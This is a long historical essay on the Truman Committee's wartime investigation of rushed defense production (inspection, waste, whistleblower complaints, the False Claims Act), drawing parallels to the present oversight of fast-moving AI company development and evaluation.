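# Wartime investigations of rushed defense production and the oversight of fast AI development

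## Production under pressure, then and now

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States converted its peacetime factories to war production so quickly that some faulty engines, steel and ships reached the armed services. Company and government inspectors examined the goods before delivery, engineers studied the ones that broke, and a Senate committee under Harry Truman, the Missouri Democrat who became president in 1945, investigated the program as a whole. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are now building in a similar hurry, and fewer outsiders have the authority to check what they make. Several writers on AI policy cite the war, usually for how much the country produced, but the ways it checked those goods are less well known.

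### The rearmament of 1940 and 1941

When Germany overran France and the Low Countries in the spring of 1940, the American army was short of nearly everything. Troops on maneuvers in 1939 and 1940 carried broomsticks in place of rifles and used trucks in place of tanks, according to *Industrial Mobilization*. Congress appropriated more than $10.5 billion at President Franklin Roosevelt's request, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. That was about a tenth of the country's annual economic output. A February 1941 news story, *Senate will debate aid bill Monday*, put the full rearmament drive at $28 billion, a looser figure that probably includes spending planned for later years. The Navy alone spent about $100 billion in the fiscal years 1941 to 1945, compared with about $3.5 billion in the First World War, according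 to *Industrial Mobilization and Material Procurement*.

In peacetime the Navy bought by sealed bid. It advertised exactly what it wanted, opened the bids on a fixed date, and gave the contract to the lowest responsible bidder at the price bid. The goods had to match the specification in every detail, and the Navy had to run the tests named in the contract even when it had no reason to doubt the seller. This system broke down in 1940 because the armed services, the merchant marine, the Allies and civilians all wanted the same goods at once, so sellers had no need to compete. Shipyards and aircraft companies also would not risk a fixed price on such costly items, or pay for the new plants themselves. On 28 June 1940 Congress let the Secretary of the Navy negotiate contracts for ships and aircraft and finance the plants to build them. The authority to negotiate later covered all wartime purchases.

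Many of the negotiated contracts were cost-plus contracts, which repay the producer's costs and add a fee. According to EBSCO's *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts*, firms new to war work could not estimate their costs while wages and material prices were swinging, and they argued that the government should carry the risk. The fee can be a percentage of the cost or a fixed sum. If a job estimated at $10 million ends up costing $15 million, a fee of 5 percent of cost rises from $500,000 to $750,000, so the contractor profits from waste. A fixed fee stays at $500,000, so waste doesn't change the contractor's profit. Under an ordinary fixed price of $10.5 million, the contractor would lose $4.5 million.

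*Acquisition in World War II* recounts that Congress outlawed contracts paying costs plus a percentage of those costs after they caused trouble in the First World War. The cost-plus contracts of 1940 and 1941 therefore carried fixed fees. They gave contractors little reason to save money, and their effect on quality is harder to judge. A contractor that gets its costs back can afford to scrap bad parts, but it has a reason to ship them if the government is also pressing it for more output every month.

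The government also paid for much of the new plant. On 10 February 1941, in the speech that led to his committee, Truman read the Senate an explanation by John W. Snyder, an official of the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body that financed factories and leased them to manufacturers. Snyder said the corporation paid for the plant, kept the title and charged a rent that was usually nominal, with an option to buy (Congressional Record, 1941). Under a second arrangement, the government repaid a manufacturer's own building costs in 60 equal monthly installments. In about six months, the corporation had committed more than $350 million, at over $2.5 million a day, to aircraft factories from San Diego to Buffalo, shipyards on the Pacific coast, and engine works in Cincinnati and Paterson, New Jersey. Truman also quoted an unnamed correspondent who concluded, "There is no risk for the prime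 contractor." The same correspondent wrote that 200 merchant ships were due by the end of 1942, all of them fully welded, a method that American yards had never used on that scale.

The new plants needed workers, and Truman complained that the big firms were taking young men and machine tools out of small Midwestern towns. Skilled workers soon ran out, so the plants hired people who had never worked in a factory and trained them quickly, often for a single operation. Many foremen and inspectors were nearly as new to the work as the people they supervised.

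### Who checked what

*Inspection* means checking a product, or the way a plant makes it, against an existing standard. It is routine, and an inspector can usually refuse the item. *Investigation* means collecting documents and testimony to answer a question about what happened, often because something has gone wrong or someone has complained. *Regulation* means making rules that bind an industry and punishing those who break them. The Truman Committee could investigate, but it could not reject an engine or write a rule. The War and Navy Departments inspected goods every day but had no mandate to question the program that produced them.

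A manufacturer's own inspectors checked the parts first and did most of the checking. Resident inspectors, government employees whom the Army or Navy stationed permanently in the plant, then decided whether to accept the finished article. The Army's Ordnance Department, which bought guns, tanks and ammunition, divided the country into districts and put inspectors in each plant that worked for it. The Army Air Forces and the Navy had their own inspectors. Many products also had to pass an acceptance test, such as running an engine for a set number of hours, before the buyer would take and pay for them. In the United States, the American Bureau of Shipping also checked merchant ships. It is a ship classification society, a private body whose surveyors check a ship's plans, steel and construction against published rules, largely so that insurers will cover the ship.

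There were never enough inspectors or laboratories. Backer, a technologist at the Army's Quartermaster Depot in Philadelphia, which handled clothing and equipment, later wrote that the depot's inspection laboratory was too small for the volume of testing the war required.

The government also relied more on inspection than a private buyer would have. A private supplier has a reason to do good work because it wants the customer's next order. According to *Industrial Mobilization and Material Procurement*, a Navy supplier had much less to fear, because the Navy could blacklist bad contractors only with difficulty, could hardly keep them on the list, and could not otherwise hold a poor record against them when they bid again. If the inspector at the plant let a bad part through, the Navy had few other ways to punish the seller.

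### Three kinds of failure

Products fail their users for different reasons, and the check that catches one kind of failure can be useless against another.

In a *failure by fraud*, someone knows the product falls short and hides it. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, employees of the aircraft engine maker Wright Aeronautical described how managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork on bad parts so the parts could go out as good ones.

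In a *failure by carelessness under pressure*, people know the standard but don't enforce it because they put the schedule first. An Army Air Forces inspector who objected to rough bearings in Wright engines was told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey."

In a *failure by ignorance*, a product may break even when people follow every rule, because nobody yet understands how it can break. Some of the welded cargo vessels called Liberty ships cracked in cold water for reasons their designers and inspectors had not foreseen.

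A careful inspector with enough time will catch most careless work. Fraud is harder to catch because the records an inspector relies on may be falsified, and it often takes an insider to expose it. Neither inspectors nor investigators can catch problems caused by ignorance until somebody does the research, because the item meets a standard that is wrong. The categories also overlap. The first two examples come from the same company, and a manager who starts by approving a rough bearing may later have a reason to get rid of the records.

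### The AI buildout

The present boom consists of data centers and frontier models. Data centers are buildings full of specialized computer chips, with the power and cooling to run them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies train and run in data centers. Data centers are roughly the counterpart of the wartime plants, and the models are the counterpart of the engines and ships those plants built.

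Most of the money goes into buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January, and Fitzgerald expects a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Not all of this spending is for AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud computing division. Cumulative spending on AI infrastructure alone had passed $1 trillion by the end of July, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026).

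| Company | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |

After inflation, the four companies plan to spend about three times as much in 2026 as Congress appropriated for defense in 1940. Their plans equal a little over 2 percent of American output, compared with about 10 percent for the 1940 appropriations and something like 40 percent for the war at its height. The AI buildout is very large for a private investment program, but it has not reorganized the whole economy as the war did.

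An engine inspector in 1942 could spend many months learning one design and its usual faults, but AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, and the new models can do things the old ones could not. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives an example that is already old. OpenAI's o1 model solved 2 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and o3, which followed within months, solved 25 percent.

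The company that builds a model does most of the checking. Its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, and the company decides what the results mean for release. The larger companies have written policies on when to run these tests. As of September 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's policy called for new tests each time a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Outside checkers, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do on their own, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, mostly work with the company's agreement. In the European Union, however, the European Commission has had legal power since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models and fine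 their makers. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results for their largest models with the government, but it did not prescribe particular tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The main gap is that no one has the role with AI that the Army had with wartime production. In 1941 the government was the customer, and its contracts gave it the right to put inspectors in the plants. AI companies spend their own and their investors' money on models they sell to everyone, so no single buyer can block a release by refusing delivery. All three kinds of failure are easy to imagine in AI development. A company could conceal a bad test result, cut testing short to meet a release date, or run every test anyone has thought of and still release a model that fails in a way none of them covered.

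### Who compares AI with the war, and who objects

People compare AI development to two quite different wartime arrangements. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was a secret program under military command. The "arsenal of democracy," Roosevelt's phrase for American war industry, consisted of many private firms working on government orders.

Official US documents have compared AI programs to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. A November 2025 executive order launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that uses the national laboratories to speed up science with AI, and described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition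 to the Manhattan Project."

In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, published in the Hamiltonian Journal, Benson Pham proposes a federally chartered, industry-led consortium, drawing on the example of the War Production Board, the agency that directed American war industry from 1942. Pham argues that private firms cannot secure enough electricity, grid connections and long-term finance by themselves, and that a state-run program would copy China's methods. The consortium would clear permits, share computing power and fund research that no single firm would pay for, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

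Pham credits the wartime model with producing more than 190,000 aircraft but doesn't explain how anyone knew they were sound. The plan calls for independent audits and Defense Department oversight, but mainly to prevent waste and favoritism, and it mentions evaluation standards only as a research topic. It gives no one the job of rejecting a bad AI model. Pham also considers it a strength that the War Production Board put industry executives in charge. The Truman Committee thought such men "unable to divorce themselves from their subconscious gravitation to their own industries," a criticism directly relevant to Pham's proposed consortium, whose board would have a private-sector majority.

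Opponents of the comparison have mostly focused on the atomic bomb. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a reply to an Energy Department post that called for one, argues that wartime secrecy silenced scientists who objected, and that fear of a German bomb kept the project going after Germany had given up on building one. The essay argues that a race with China would repeat both mistakes, and calls instead for a global effort to keep AI out of military hands. Its argument about secrecy is a serious objection to using the Manhattan Project as a model. But it does not apply to the ordinary war plants, where the government bought in bulk and inspected as it bought, and the essay does not discuss inspection.

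Hastings-Woodhouse is an exception. The paper takes no position on whether Washington should run a single AGI project, but it describes what such a project would need in order to be safe, and most of those requirements concern oversight. Technical teams would have to report dangerous capabilities when they appeared. Staff could dissent through a formal channel, with a stand-in to argue their case so that they stayed anonymous. An expert board with authority from Congress could block the training of a new model, and an internal audit team would examine how the project handled risk. The paper's precedent for urgent warnings is an American intelligence channel from 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The design assumes that the government owns the project, which would give the government at least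 as much access as the Army had in the plants of 1941 and far more than any government now has inside an AI company.

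## How the Truman Committee was set up and how it worked

Early in 1941 Truman heard that contractors were wasting money on Fort Leonard Wood, an Army camp under construction in his home state. He drove there to look and kept going for about 10,000 miles, visiting military sites from the Midwest to Florida. He saw building materials ruined in the snow and hundreds of men "just standing around collecting their pay," according to *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII*, a profile by the Levin Center, an oversight institute at Wayne State University's law school.

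Truman's speech to the Senate on 10 February was mostly about who got the contracts. The Congressional Record shows him going through the War Department's construction jobs one by one. A three-man board rated building firms and recommended them for work. One member, F. Blossom, belonged to the New York firm Sanderson & Porter, which had received an $11.6 million contract for an ordnance plant in Illinois. Another New York firm got a $9 million contract for Camp Blanding in Florida and, eight days later, about $8 million more. The work there was 48 percent done by 27 December and was due to be finished on 15 January.

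Much of Truman's information was secondhand. He kept saying "I am told," warned that one charge still needed verification, and asked for a committee that could examine every contract and check whether the rumors were true. He called cost-plus contracts "an abomination" but did not propose to end them, since he could not see how else the Army could have met the emergency. He wanted them supervised, arguing that a bank does its teller no favor by leaving him unwatched, because guarding the money is better than prosecuting him after he has taken it. He said almost nothing about faulty goods. The committee began investigating faulty engines and steel later, largely because of letters from people inside the plants.

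Roosevelt had his own reason to accept an inquiry. Representative Edward Cox of Georgia, a Democrat hostile to the New Deal, had joined Republicans in attacking waste in military spending. Roosevelt preferred an inquiry under Truman, whom he didn't expect to go out of his way to embarrass the administration, according to Defense Media Network's *Senator Harry S Truman and the Truman Committee*. The Senate's Military Affairs Committee sent the resolution forward on 22 February with Truman's short report, *Appointment of special committee* (1941), whose title still gave the number of members as five. The Senate unanimously approved a seven-member committee on 1 March.

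The Truman Committee was a select committee, which a legislature creates outside its permanent committees to handle a single subject, often for a limited time. Truman therefore had to keep asking the Senate for more time and money. He also resisted pressure from Roosevelt to fill the seats with New Deal loyalists, according to the Levin Center. The first members were two Republicans, Owen Brewster of Maine and Joseph Ball of Minnesota, and five Democrats: Truman, Monrad Wallgren of Washington, James Mead of New York, Tom Connally of Texas and Carl Hayden of Arizona. Three more senators joined in October 1941.

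The Senate initially gave the committee $15,000, about one dollar for every $700,000 that Congress had appropriated for defense in 1940. High (1943), in the *American Mercury*, thought senators were stingy because they expected little from the inquiry. The budget rose to $50,000 by the fall of 1941 and to about $200,000 by early 1943, when *Time* counted twelve investigators and eighteen clerks and stenographers. Over its seven years the committee spent less than $1 million.

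Truman asked the attorney general to recommend a lawyer to run the staff and got Hugh Fulton, a 32-year-old Justice Department prosecutor. Drummond's *Keeping Watch on the Home Front* describes their first meeting, where Fulton asked whether the inquiry would be a whitewash and Truman promised to pursue it whatever the consequences. Fulton hired mostly lawyers at the start of their careers.

### The Civil War committee and the British one

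Before his first hearing, Truman read the reports of the Joint Committee on the Conduct of the War, which Congress created in December 1861 after early Union defeats. Its members, led by Senator Benjamin Wade of Ohio, questioned generals about lost battles and pressed Abraham Lincoln to dismiss commanders whose politics they distrusted. According to Defense Media Network, Robert E. Lee joked that the committee was worth two divisions to the Confederacy. The committee heard witnesses in secret, and an accused officer might never learn who had testified against him. After one such inquiry, the Army imprisoned Brigadier General Charles Stone for six months without charge.

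Truman concluded that people who misunderstood the purpose of investigating committees had abused them, and he wanted his own to act as a "benevolent policeman." It would investigate contracts, plants and supplies, but not battles or the choice of commanders. Most senior officers still expected the worst. George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, did not, and told the others that members of Congress were "just as patriotic as we are."

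High counted 116 congressional investigations into how the government had run the First World War. Congress held all of them after the fighting ended, when it was too late to fix anything.

Britain set up a wartime spending committee before the Truman Committee existed. In December 1939 the House of Commons appointed a Select Committee on National Expenditure, reviving a kind of committee it had used in 1917, under the Conservative Sir John Wardlaw-Milne. Its task was to look for economies consistent with the policy that the government had already decided. The House had therefore barred it from examining strategy, which Truman avoided by choice. The British members split into subcommittees, visited factories and depots, and took all their evidence in private. They published reports without the testimony, and could write to the prime minister instead when a matter was too secret to print.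 Departments replied to their recommendations.

The British method kept secrets well and gave officials little reason to stonewall. But ministers and contractors had less to fear from it because they did not have to answer questions in front of reporters. The limit on the committee's subject did not keep its chairman, Wardlaw-Milne, out of strategy. In July 1942 he moved a vote of no confidence in Winston Churchill's direction of the war and lost heavily.

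### From a lead to a report

Most inquiries began with a letter, a newspaper clipping or a senator's complaint. Truman and Fulton went through them at about seven each morning in a small room beside Truman's office that they called the "doghouse." Sometimes the committee opened an inquiry because so many people had written about the same problem. In February 1943 an Illinois housewife wrote that she couldn't get sugar to can her fruit, and by the end of March the staff had several hundred similar letters. Truman told the Senate that he had ordered a full investigation, and the Office of Price Administration, which ran rationing, promptly released more sugar, according to High. When a committee member brought in a problem, Truman usually told him to look into it himself and to form a subcommittee if he needed one.

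The staff then read contracts, company records and official correspondence. The Senate had given the committee the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The staff found that repair yards on the West Coast were charging the government peacetime hourly rates while working around the clock, which made their profits enormous. The files included a letter in which one admiral warned another that the matter would be "extremely difficult to explain to the Truman Committee."

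Members also visited plants. In April 1942 they toured Ford's works in Michigan, where the company had promised to build thousands of bombers on a mile-long assembly line at Willow Run but had fallen behind. The committee criticized Ford for choosing an assembly line and for its inexperience with large aircraft, but acknowledged that by 1943 Ford was solving many of the problems.

The committee often heard witnesses in private before holding public hearings. It held about 300 closed sessions and 432 public hearings and called nearly 1,800 witnesses. (HistoryNet, a history magazine publisher, gives 732 hearings, the sum of the two figures.) Closed sessions let workers accuse employers without the accusations appearing in the next day's paper, and let senators drop false charges before they hurt anyone.

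A case from Dallas shows how the private and public stages worked together. In 1943 Connally and some leading citizens complained that the North American Aviation plant there was wasting labor. Wallgren and a Republican member, Homer Ferguson of Michigan, heard about 250 witnesses in private. The committee then gave the record to Charles E. Wilson of the War Production Board, who was in charge of aircraft production. That October, the Truman Committee (1943) announced in a press release that Wilson agreed the plant had to become more efficient and had promised to go there to make sure it did.

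The committee asked the War Department to back Wilson and said it would check on progress. It also called a public hearing for the following week, where Paul McNutt, head of the War Manpower Commission, would have to defend declaring Dallas a critical labor area. The plant accounted for 87 percent of the expected demand for labor there, and Wilson thought the plant could not usefully employ more people. By the time the public heard of the case, an official with authority over the plant had already accepted the finding.

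Truman and Fulton drafted the committee's major reports. The staff normally showed the draft to the agency under investigation before publication so that officials could point out factual mistakes. This also gave the agency a chance to fix problems before the report came out and take some of the credit. In January 1942, for example, Roosevelt announced the War Production Board days before the committee published its first annual report, which attacked the confusion that the board was meant to end.

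The members met in Truman's office and went through the text of each report point by point until they had settled every disagreement. They published 51 reports this way, 32 of them under Truman, and the full set ran to almost 2,000 pages.

The committee could not issue orders or punish anyone. To ensure quick action on its findings, the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission and the War Production Board each assigned it a full-time representative. Many cases ended without a report. High writes that a Cabinet member was about to pay a man $1.5 million for his interest in something the government was taking over. Truman telephoned to say the figure was too high and he might have to investigate, and the man got $175,000. High does not name the official, so the story is hard to check, but Drummond also writes that a phone call was often enough.

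Follow-up was the weakest stage of the committee's work. In March 1943, two years after the committee was set up, Time noted that it would have to repeat much of its first annual report in its second and criticize many of the same men.

### Unanimity, strategy and the press

Unanimous reports made it harder for officials to dismiss the committee's criticism as party politics, because both Democrats and Republicans had signed every attack on the Democratic administration and every passage that cleared it. The need for unanimity also made members stick to what they could prove, in keeping with Truman's motto, "There is no substitute for facts." A claim based only on one senator's suspicion would have been rejected at the meeting in Truman's office.

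The committee's findings sometimes favored the company. It spent two years investigating magnesium, a light metal needed for aircraft and incendiary bombs. Many people blamed the shortage on a deal between Dow Chemical and the German firm I.G. Farben. Time reported that the committee found Dow had never limited its output and praised the company. The committee condemned Basic Magnesium, a firm with little money or experience that had won the contract for a huge plant in Nevada. The plant's cost had climbed from $70 million to $133 million, and the firm still made $376,176 on the contract.

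Because the committee's reports had to be unanimous, any member could keep a subject out of a report by refusing to sign, and nobody outside the committee would know.

The committee promised to stay out of strategy, which the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Fighting Waste* counts among its virtues, but it kept that promise loosely. Its members did not second-guess campaigns, but in August 1941 they accused the generals of running the defense effort "along Civil war lines," and in 1943 they were asking how big the Army should be. They also opposed the Navy's plan to use tank-carrying barges designed by its own Bureau of Ships when a better boat by the New Orleans builder Andrew Higgins was available. The Navy gave way, adopted the Higgins design, and then reorganized the bureau. Landing craft affect where an army can land, so this dispute at least bordered on strategy. The committee stayed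 out of trouble because it argued about equipment and numbers, on which it could collect evidence.

The committee had a head of public relations, Walter Hehmeyer, and its members knew the value of a well-timed press release. Even so, Truman told his colleagues not to chase publicity, and the committee told the public it did not seek headlines. In a national radio address on 24 March 1941, Truman said there would be "no attempt to muckrake the defense program," but promised not to avoid unsavory subjects. He asked listeners to send in facts, and thousands of people wrote. He plainly enjoyed the attention, and listed for his wife the newspapers that had put him on the front page. Two years after the address, he was on the cover of Time.

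The committee showed restraint more in the timing of its publicity than in the amount. It generally gathered its evidence before talking to reporters, and it tried to have a correction under way by then. It needed the press because it had no power to give orders.

### The Army camps, from first visit to remedy

The committee investigated Army camps first. This was a shrewd choice because anybody could understand a barracks that cost too much, no military secret was involved, and the complaints came from every region. The members visited nine typical camps and held hearings there.

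They found overruns nearly everywhere. At Fort Leonard Wood the contract included 17 miles of railroad to bring in supplies, but the builders could not finish the line in time, and trucks brought in all the lumber. At Camp Blanding the contractor doubled its profit by using subcontractors, which its agreement forbade. Drummond adds that one engineering company was earning profits of 1,478 percent. That figure probably compares the company's fee with what it had earned in an ordinary year. It can't be a return on the contract, because the fees were only about 3 percent of estimated cost.

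| Project | Original estimate | Later figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at Indiantown Gap, Pennsylvania | $125,000 | $1.7 million | 14 |
| Work at a camp in Texas | $480,000 | $2.5 million | 5 |
| Army camps, airfields and similar projects together | $645 million at most | $984 million | 1.5 |

Writers repeat the misleading figures in the first two rows. Whole camps of the period cost between $6 million and $20 million, so an estimate of $125,000 can only have covered part of the work at Indiantown Gap. The bottom row comes from Brigadier General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army construction. Time reported that he told a House committee the Army had underestimated its costs by at least $339 million. That overrun of about half is bad, but far below the fourteen times implied by the Indiantown Gap figures.

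According to Time, the committee reported in August 1941 that at least $100 million, or about 12 percent, of the $828 million spent on 229 housing projects was wasted. The committee blamed the Army for having no adequate plans and for ignoring what it should have learned in the First World War.

The Quartermaster Corps, the supply branch in charge of construction, had a defense that it was not free to make. Regional boards with only one Quartermaster member picked the sites, and local politics usually influenced the choice. Congress had voted the money late, so the Corps paid for speed in overtime and high wages. It had also done its main job of housing the soldiers in time, as Time magazine conceded. Some of the $100 million was therefore the cost of haste, though the committee could not say exactly how much. But haste does not explain Camp Blanding, where about 40 percent of the land lay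 below the level of a nearby lake and the Army spent $740,000 on drainage and on replacing muck with sand.

Those Blanding figures came from Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who had inspected the camps by himself on an expense account of $248.67, according to Time. The War Department had put Somervell in charge of construction before the Senate created the committee. In the spring of 1941 it took 30 percent of the construction work, mainly airfields and Atlantic bases, away from the Quartermaster Corps. It then drafted its own bill to give the rest to the Corps of Engineers, with the support of the secretary of war and Marshall, and the transfer took effect in December 1941. The Army also revised how it awarded contracts.

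The Truman Committee was one of several pressures on a department that had already begun to act, so the common account that it saved $250 million by recommending the transfer gives it too much credit. It probably made the change harder to resist, since a public report signed by both Republicans and Democrats left the Quartermaster General with few allies.

The committee kept finding the same faults. Later in 1941 Truman heard testimony about two Army ordnance projects in Tennessee. The Army had estimated their cost at $20 million, using labor and material costs from the First World War. Five months later the estimate was $51 million, according to Time.

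### Where the $15 billion comes from

The figure of $250 million in savings came from Somervell, as Time and High both reported in 1943, but neither article shows how he calculated it. He had an interest in the figure because the saving came from a reorganization he had led. Later writers, including the Levin Center and Defense Media Network, repeat it without naming him. The figure is two and a half times the waste the committee found in the camps, so it cannot be money recovered from them. It makes sense only as an estimate of what the Army avoided spending on later construction. It would be a saving of 8 percent on a program of about $3 billion, which is believable.

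The committee's total savings are much less certain. In March 1943, Time put them in the "billions," crediting both what the investigators had uncovered and the waste that fear of the committee had prevented. That September, High estimated "at least a billion dollars," a quarter of it from the camps. The $10 billion to $15 billion quoted today appeared later. The Levin Center cites the HistoryNet article for it, and HistoryNet gives $15 billion as Truman's own estimate. Defense Media Network and Fandom's *Truman Committee*, a wiki page, repeat the total. None of these sources explains how Truman reached it.

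Congress's own histories also differ on how much the committee saved. The U.S. Senate Historical Office credits it with saving billions, while another Senate history, *The Truman Committee*, and the Capitol Visitor Center refer only to "millions of dollars in cost overruns."

The size of the estimated $15 billion saving is a reason to doubt it. Drummond puts the cost of American war production at $304 billion, so the saving would be 5 percent of the total. It would also be sixty times the camp saving, which is the best documented. Many of the committee's 51 reports dealt with shortages, labor or delays, where money was not the main issue. Deterrence could account for some of the difference, but nobody can measure how much firms would have padded their contracts without the committee. The estimate also leaves out costs, such as the time officials spent answering questions.

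The $15 billion savings figure is best read as the chairman's guess about his own work. A named witness supports savings in the hundreds of millions, and a billion or more is possible. It is much safer to say that the committee paid for itself, because it cost less than $1 million. If only one percent of Somervell's $250 million was real, the savings were still more than twice the cost. None of these sums covers the lives at stake in cases such as the aircraft engines from Lockland, Ohio. The main worry with the AI investigating committee now proposed in Congress is also harm, not overspending.

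### The critics

The most serious challenge to the committee came after Pearl Harbor. Congress declared war on Japan on 8 December 1941, and critics in the White House and in Congress called for the committee to disband. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, was among the officials who wanted it gone. Their worry was reasonable, because preparing testimony took officers' time away from buying tanks, and the Civil War committee had shown that legislators could harm an army in the field.

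Truman's committee answered on 10 December that in eight months it had drawn attention to many things holding back production, and that the war made this work more urgent. The best evidence for its side came within weeks, when Roosevelt replaced a weak production agency with the War Production Board, and Time magazine gave the committee much of the credit. The Civil War comparison was also hard to sustain because the members generally left military campaigns alone. The Senate kept the committee going until 1948.

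A second complaint was that the committee avoided awkward subjects. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People accused military contractors of refusing to hire Black workers, and by August 1941 the *Chicago Defender*, a leading Black newspaper, was reporting fears that the committee would avoid the issue. The committee's surviving records include files on racial discrimination, so complaints did reach the staff, but the files don't show that the committee investigated them. Connally, a Texan and one of the original seven members, fought civil rights bills in the Senate, and the unanimity rule gave him an effective veto.

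The committee did investigate one senator, Albert "Happy" Chandler of Kentucky, after an opponent in the 1942 Democratic primary accused him of accepting from a war contractor a swimming pool built with scarce steel and brass. It found no evidence that Chandler had tried to help the contractor. Critics called that election-season politics, and the finding does not fully answer the objection, since the gift was improper whether or not Chandler helped the contractor in return.

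The committee's treatment of Roosevelt is harder to judge. It avoided criticizing him directly in its reports, but when the Republican Arthur Vandenberg asked on the Senate floor who was to blame for the disorganized defense effort, Truman conceded that it was the White House. The inquiry also helped Truman's party. His daughter Margaret wrote that it had "stolen all the thunder" from Republican criticism of the war, and it made him vice president. These benefits do not show that the reports were slanted, and the Republicans on the committee signed all of them.

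Truman did not fix the problem he had complained about most in February 1941. He wanted war work to go to small firms in towns like those of Missouri, but the largest manufacturers came out of the war bigger than before. His biographer Alonzo Hamby doubted that the government could ever have run the war effort through tens of thousands of small shops.

Much of what people admired about the committee was custom and depended on the chairman. The resolution did not require it to issue unanimous reports, hear testimony in private first, or let agencies correct drafts. In 1948 the Senate handed the committee's files to a new subcommittee on investigations, which it soon made permanent. Joseph McCarthy of Wisconsin, who had sat on the Truman Committee in its last years, became the subcommittee's chairman in 1953 and used the same subpoena power to hunt for communists in the State Department and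 the Army. The Democratic members walked out within months.

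## Complaints from workers and inspectors

The Truman Committee had too few investigators to search thousands of war plants for bad work, so it depended on people inside the plants who noticed something wrong and were willing to tell a senator. Employees of AI companies are in a similar position today because they know things about their employers' models that outsiders can't see.

### From a letter to a witness

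In a March 1941 radio appeal, Truman asked for "information of irregularities, based on facts, where the Government's interests have been violated," according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. He also told listeners that a person who sold poor products for defense use was no different from a draft dodger.

*The Truman Committee*, a news review article of about 1944, reports that hundreds of letters were still arriving three years later and that outside tips still started most inquiries. The committee favored suggestions from people close to the work. Other writers promised facts but sent little more than anger at union leaders and contractors.

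In *Oral History Interview with Wilbur D. Sparks* (Hess, 1969), Sparks, who joined the staff in October 1941 straight out of law school, explained how it handled complaints. A single investigator took on each subject, answered all the mail about it, and stayed with it through any hearing. The first step was usually a letter to the agency concerned. It described the allegation without taking a position and asked for the agency's account. Letters to the War Production Board went to a liaison officer, Edwin Locke, who passed them to the right division and sent back the replies.

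Writing to the officials responsible for a problem was an easy way to clear up misunderstandings. But it let those officials give their account first, and a letter that repeated a detail from the shop floor might help a manager guess who had complained.

In more serious cases the investigator went to the site, interviewed people, and picked witnesses who had seen part of what happened. Sparks said that for an inquiry into badly built war housing, the staff would often bring an inspector or a foreman to Washington to describe the defects. The investigators needed help from people who knew what sound construction looked like, since only one of them (a former FBI agent) had long experience of investigations and the staff had five to fifteen inquiries going at once.

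The staff could also check a complaint against the records. Sparks remembered no agency refusing them information. The armed services sometimes opened their files and left the investigators to search, but even that was enough to test a claim that somebody had altered a document. In 1968, when Sparks was working for another Senate committee, he said agencies by then often stalled or refused.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the letters proved useful. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the committee published at most one report for every 40 letters. That ratio is a poor measure of the letters' value, because several hundred concerned canning sugar alone and many complaints ended with a telephone call. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that a small share of the letters started a large share of the inquiries.

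### What a complaint could cost

The Senate historians found that some Army officials called it "insubordination" to write to elected officials about wrongdoing in the plants. The term fits soldiers better than civilians, and many of the Army's inspectors were civilians. The Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912 guaranteed federal civil servants the right to give information to Congress and its committees. But it set no penalty for superiors who punished them for doing so, which made the right hard to enforce for inspectors such as those at the Wright engine plant in Lockland, Ohio.

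Workers at private companies had even less protection. Unless a union contract prevented it, their employer could fire them for almost any reason. Men of draft age also usually depended on their employer to request their deferment. From 1943, in many areas, a worker who left an essential plant needed a formal release before another employer could hire him. The committee could hear these workers in private, and officials knew it might embarrass anyone who punished them, but it had no power to restore their jobs.

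Wrong accusations also did damage. Dow Chemical spent two years under suspicion over magnesium before the committee cleared it. The charge against Senator Chandler came from his opponent in a primary election. Fired workers, losing bidders, and union and company officials in the middle of a dispute all had reasons to exaggerate, and the staff often could not tell whether they had until it investigated. In Dallas, the senators heard about 250 people before passing on the evidence about the aircraft plant. If each witness lost half a day, the hearings took up 125 working days, which is not much for a plant with tens of thousands of employees. They were a greater burden on a small staff with a dozen other cases.

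The committee's best protection against false charges was showing draft reports to those it criticized. George Meader, an assistant counsel from 1943, said in *Oral History Interview with George Meader* (Morrissey, 1965) that companies and individuals got the same chance to reply as agencies. They had a day or two to mark factual errors and inferences they thought unfair. If they could not settle a point with the staff, the senators sometimes heard them in private. Meader thought this was fair to the accused and made the reports more accurate. It did not help companies that had already received bad press after a public hearing.

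### Suing on the government's behalf

A worker who knew of fraud could also go to court. Congress passed the False Claims Act in March 1863, after contractors had cheated the Union Army with bad goods and inflated bills. It allowed any private person to sue a fraudulent contractor in the government's name, in what lawyers call a *qui tam* suit. A contractor who lost owed twice the government's loss plus $2,000 for each false claim, and the person who sued received half of the total.

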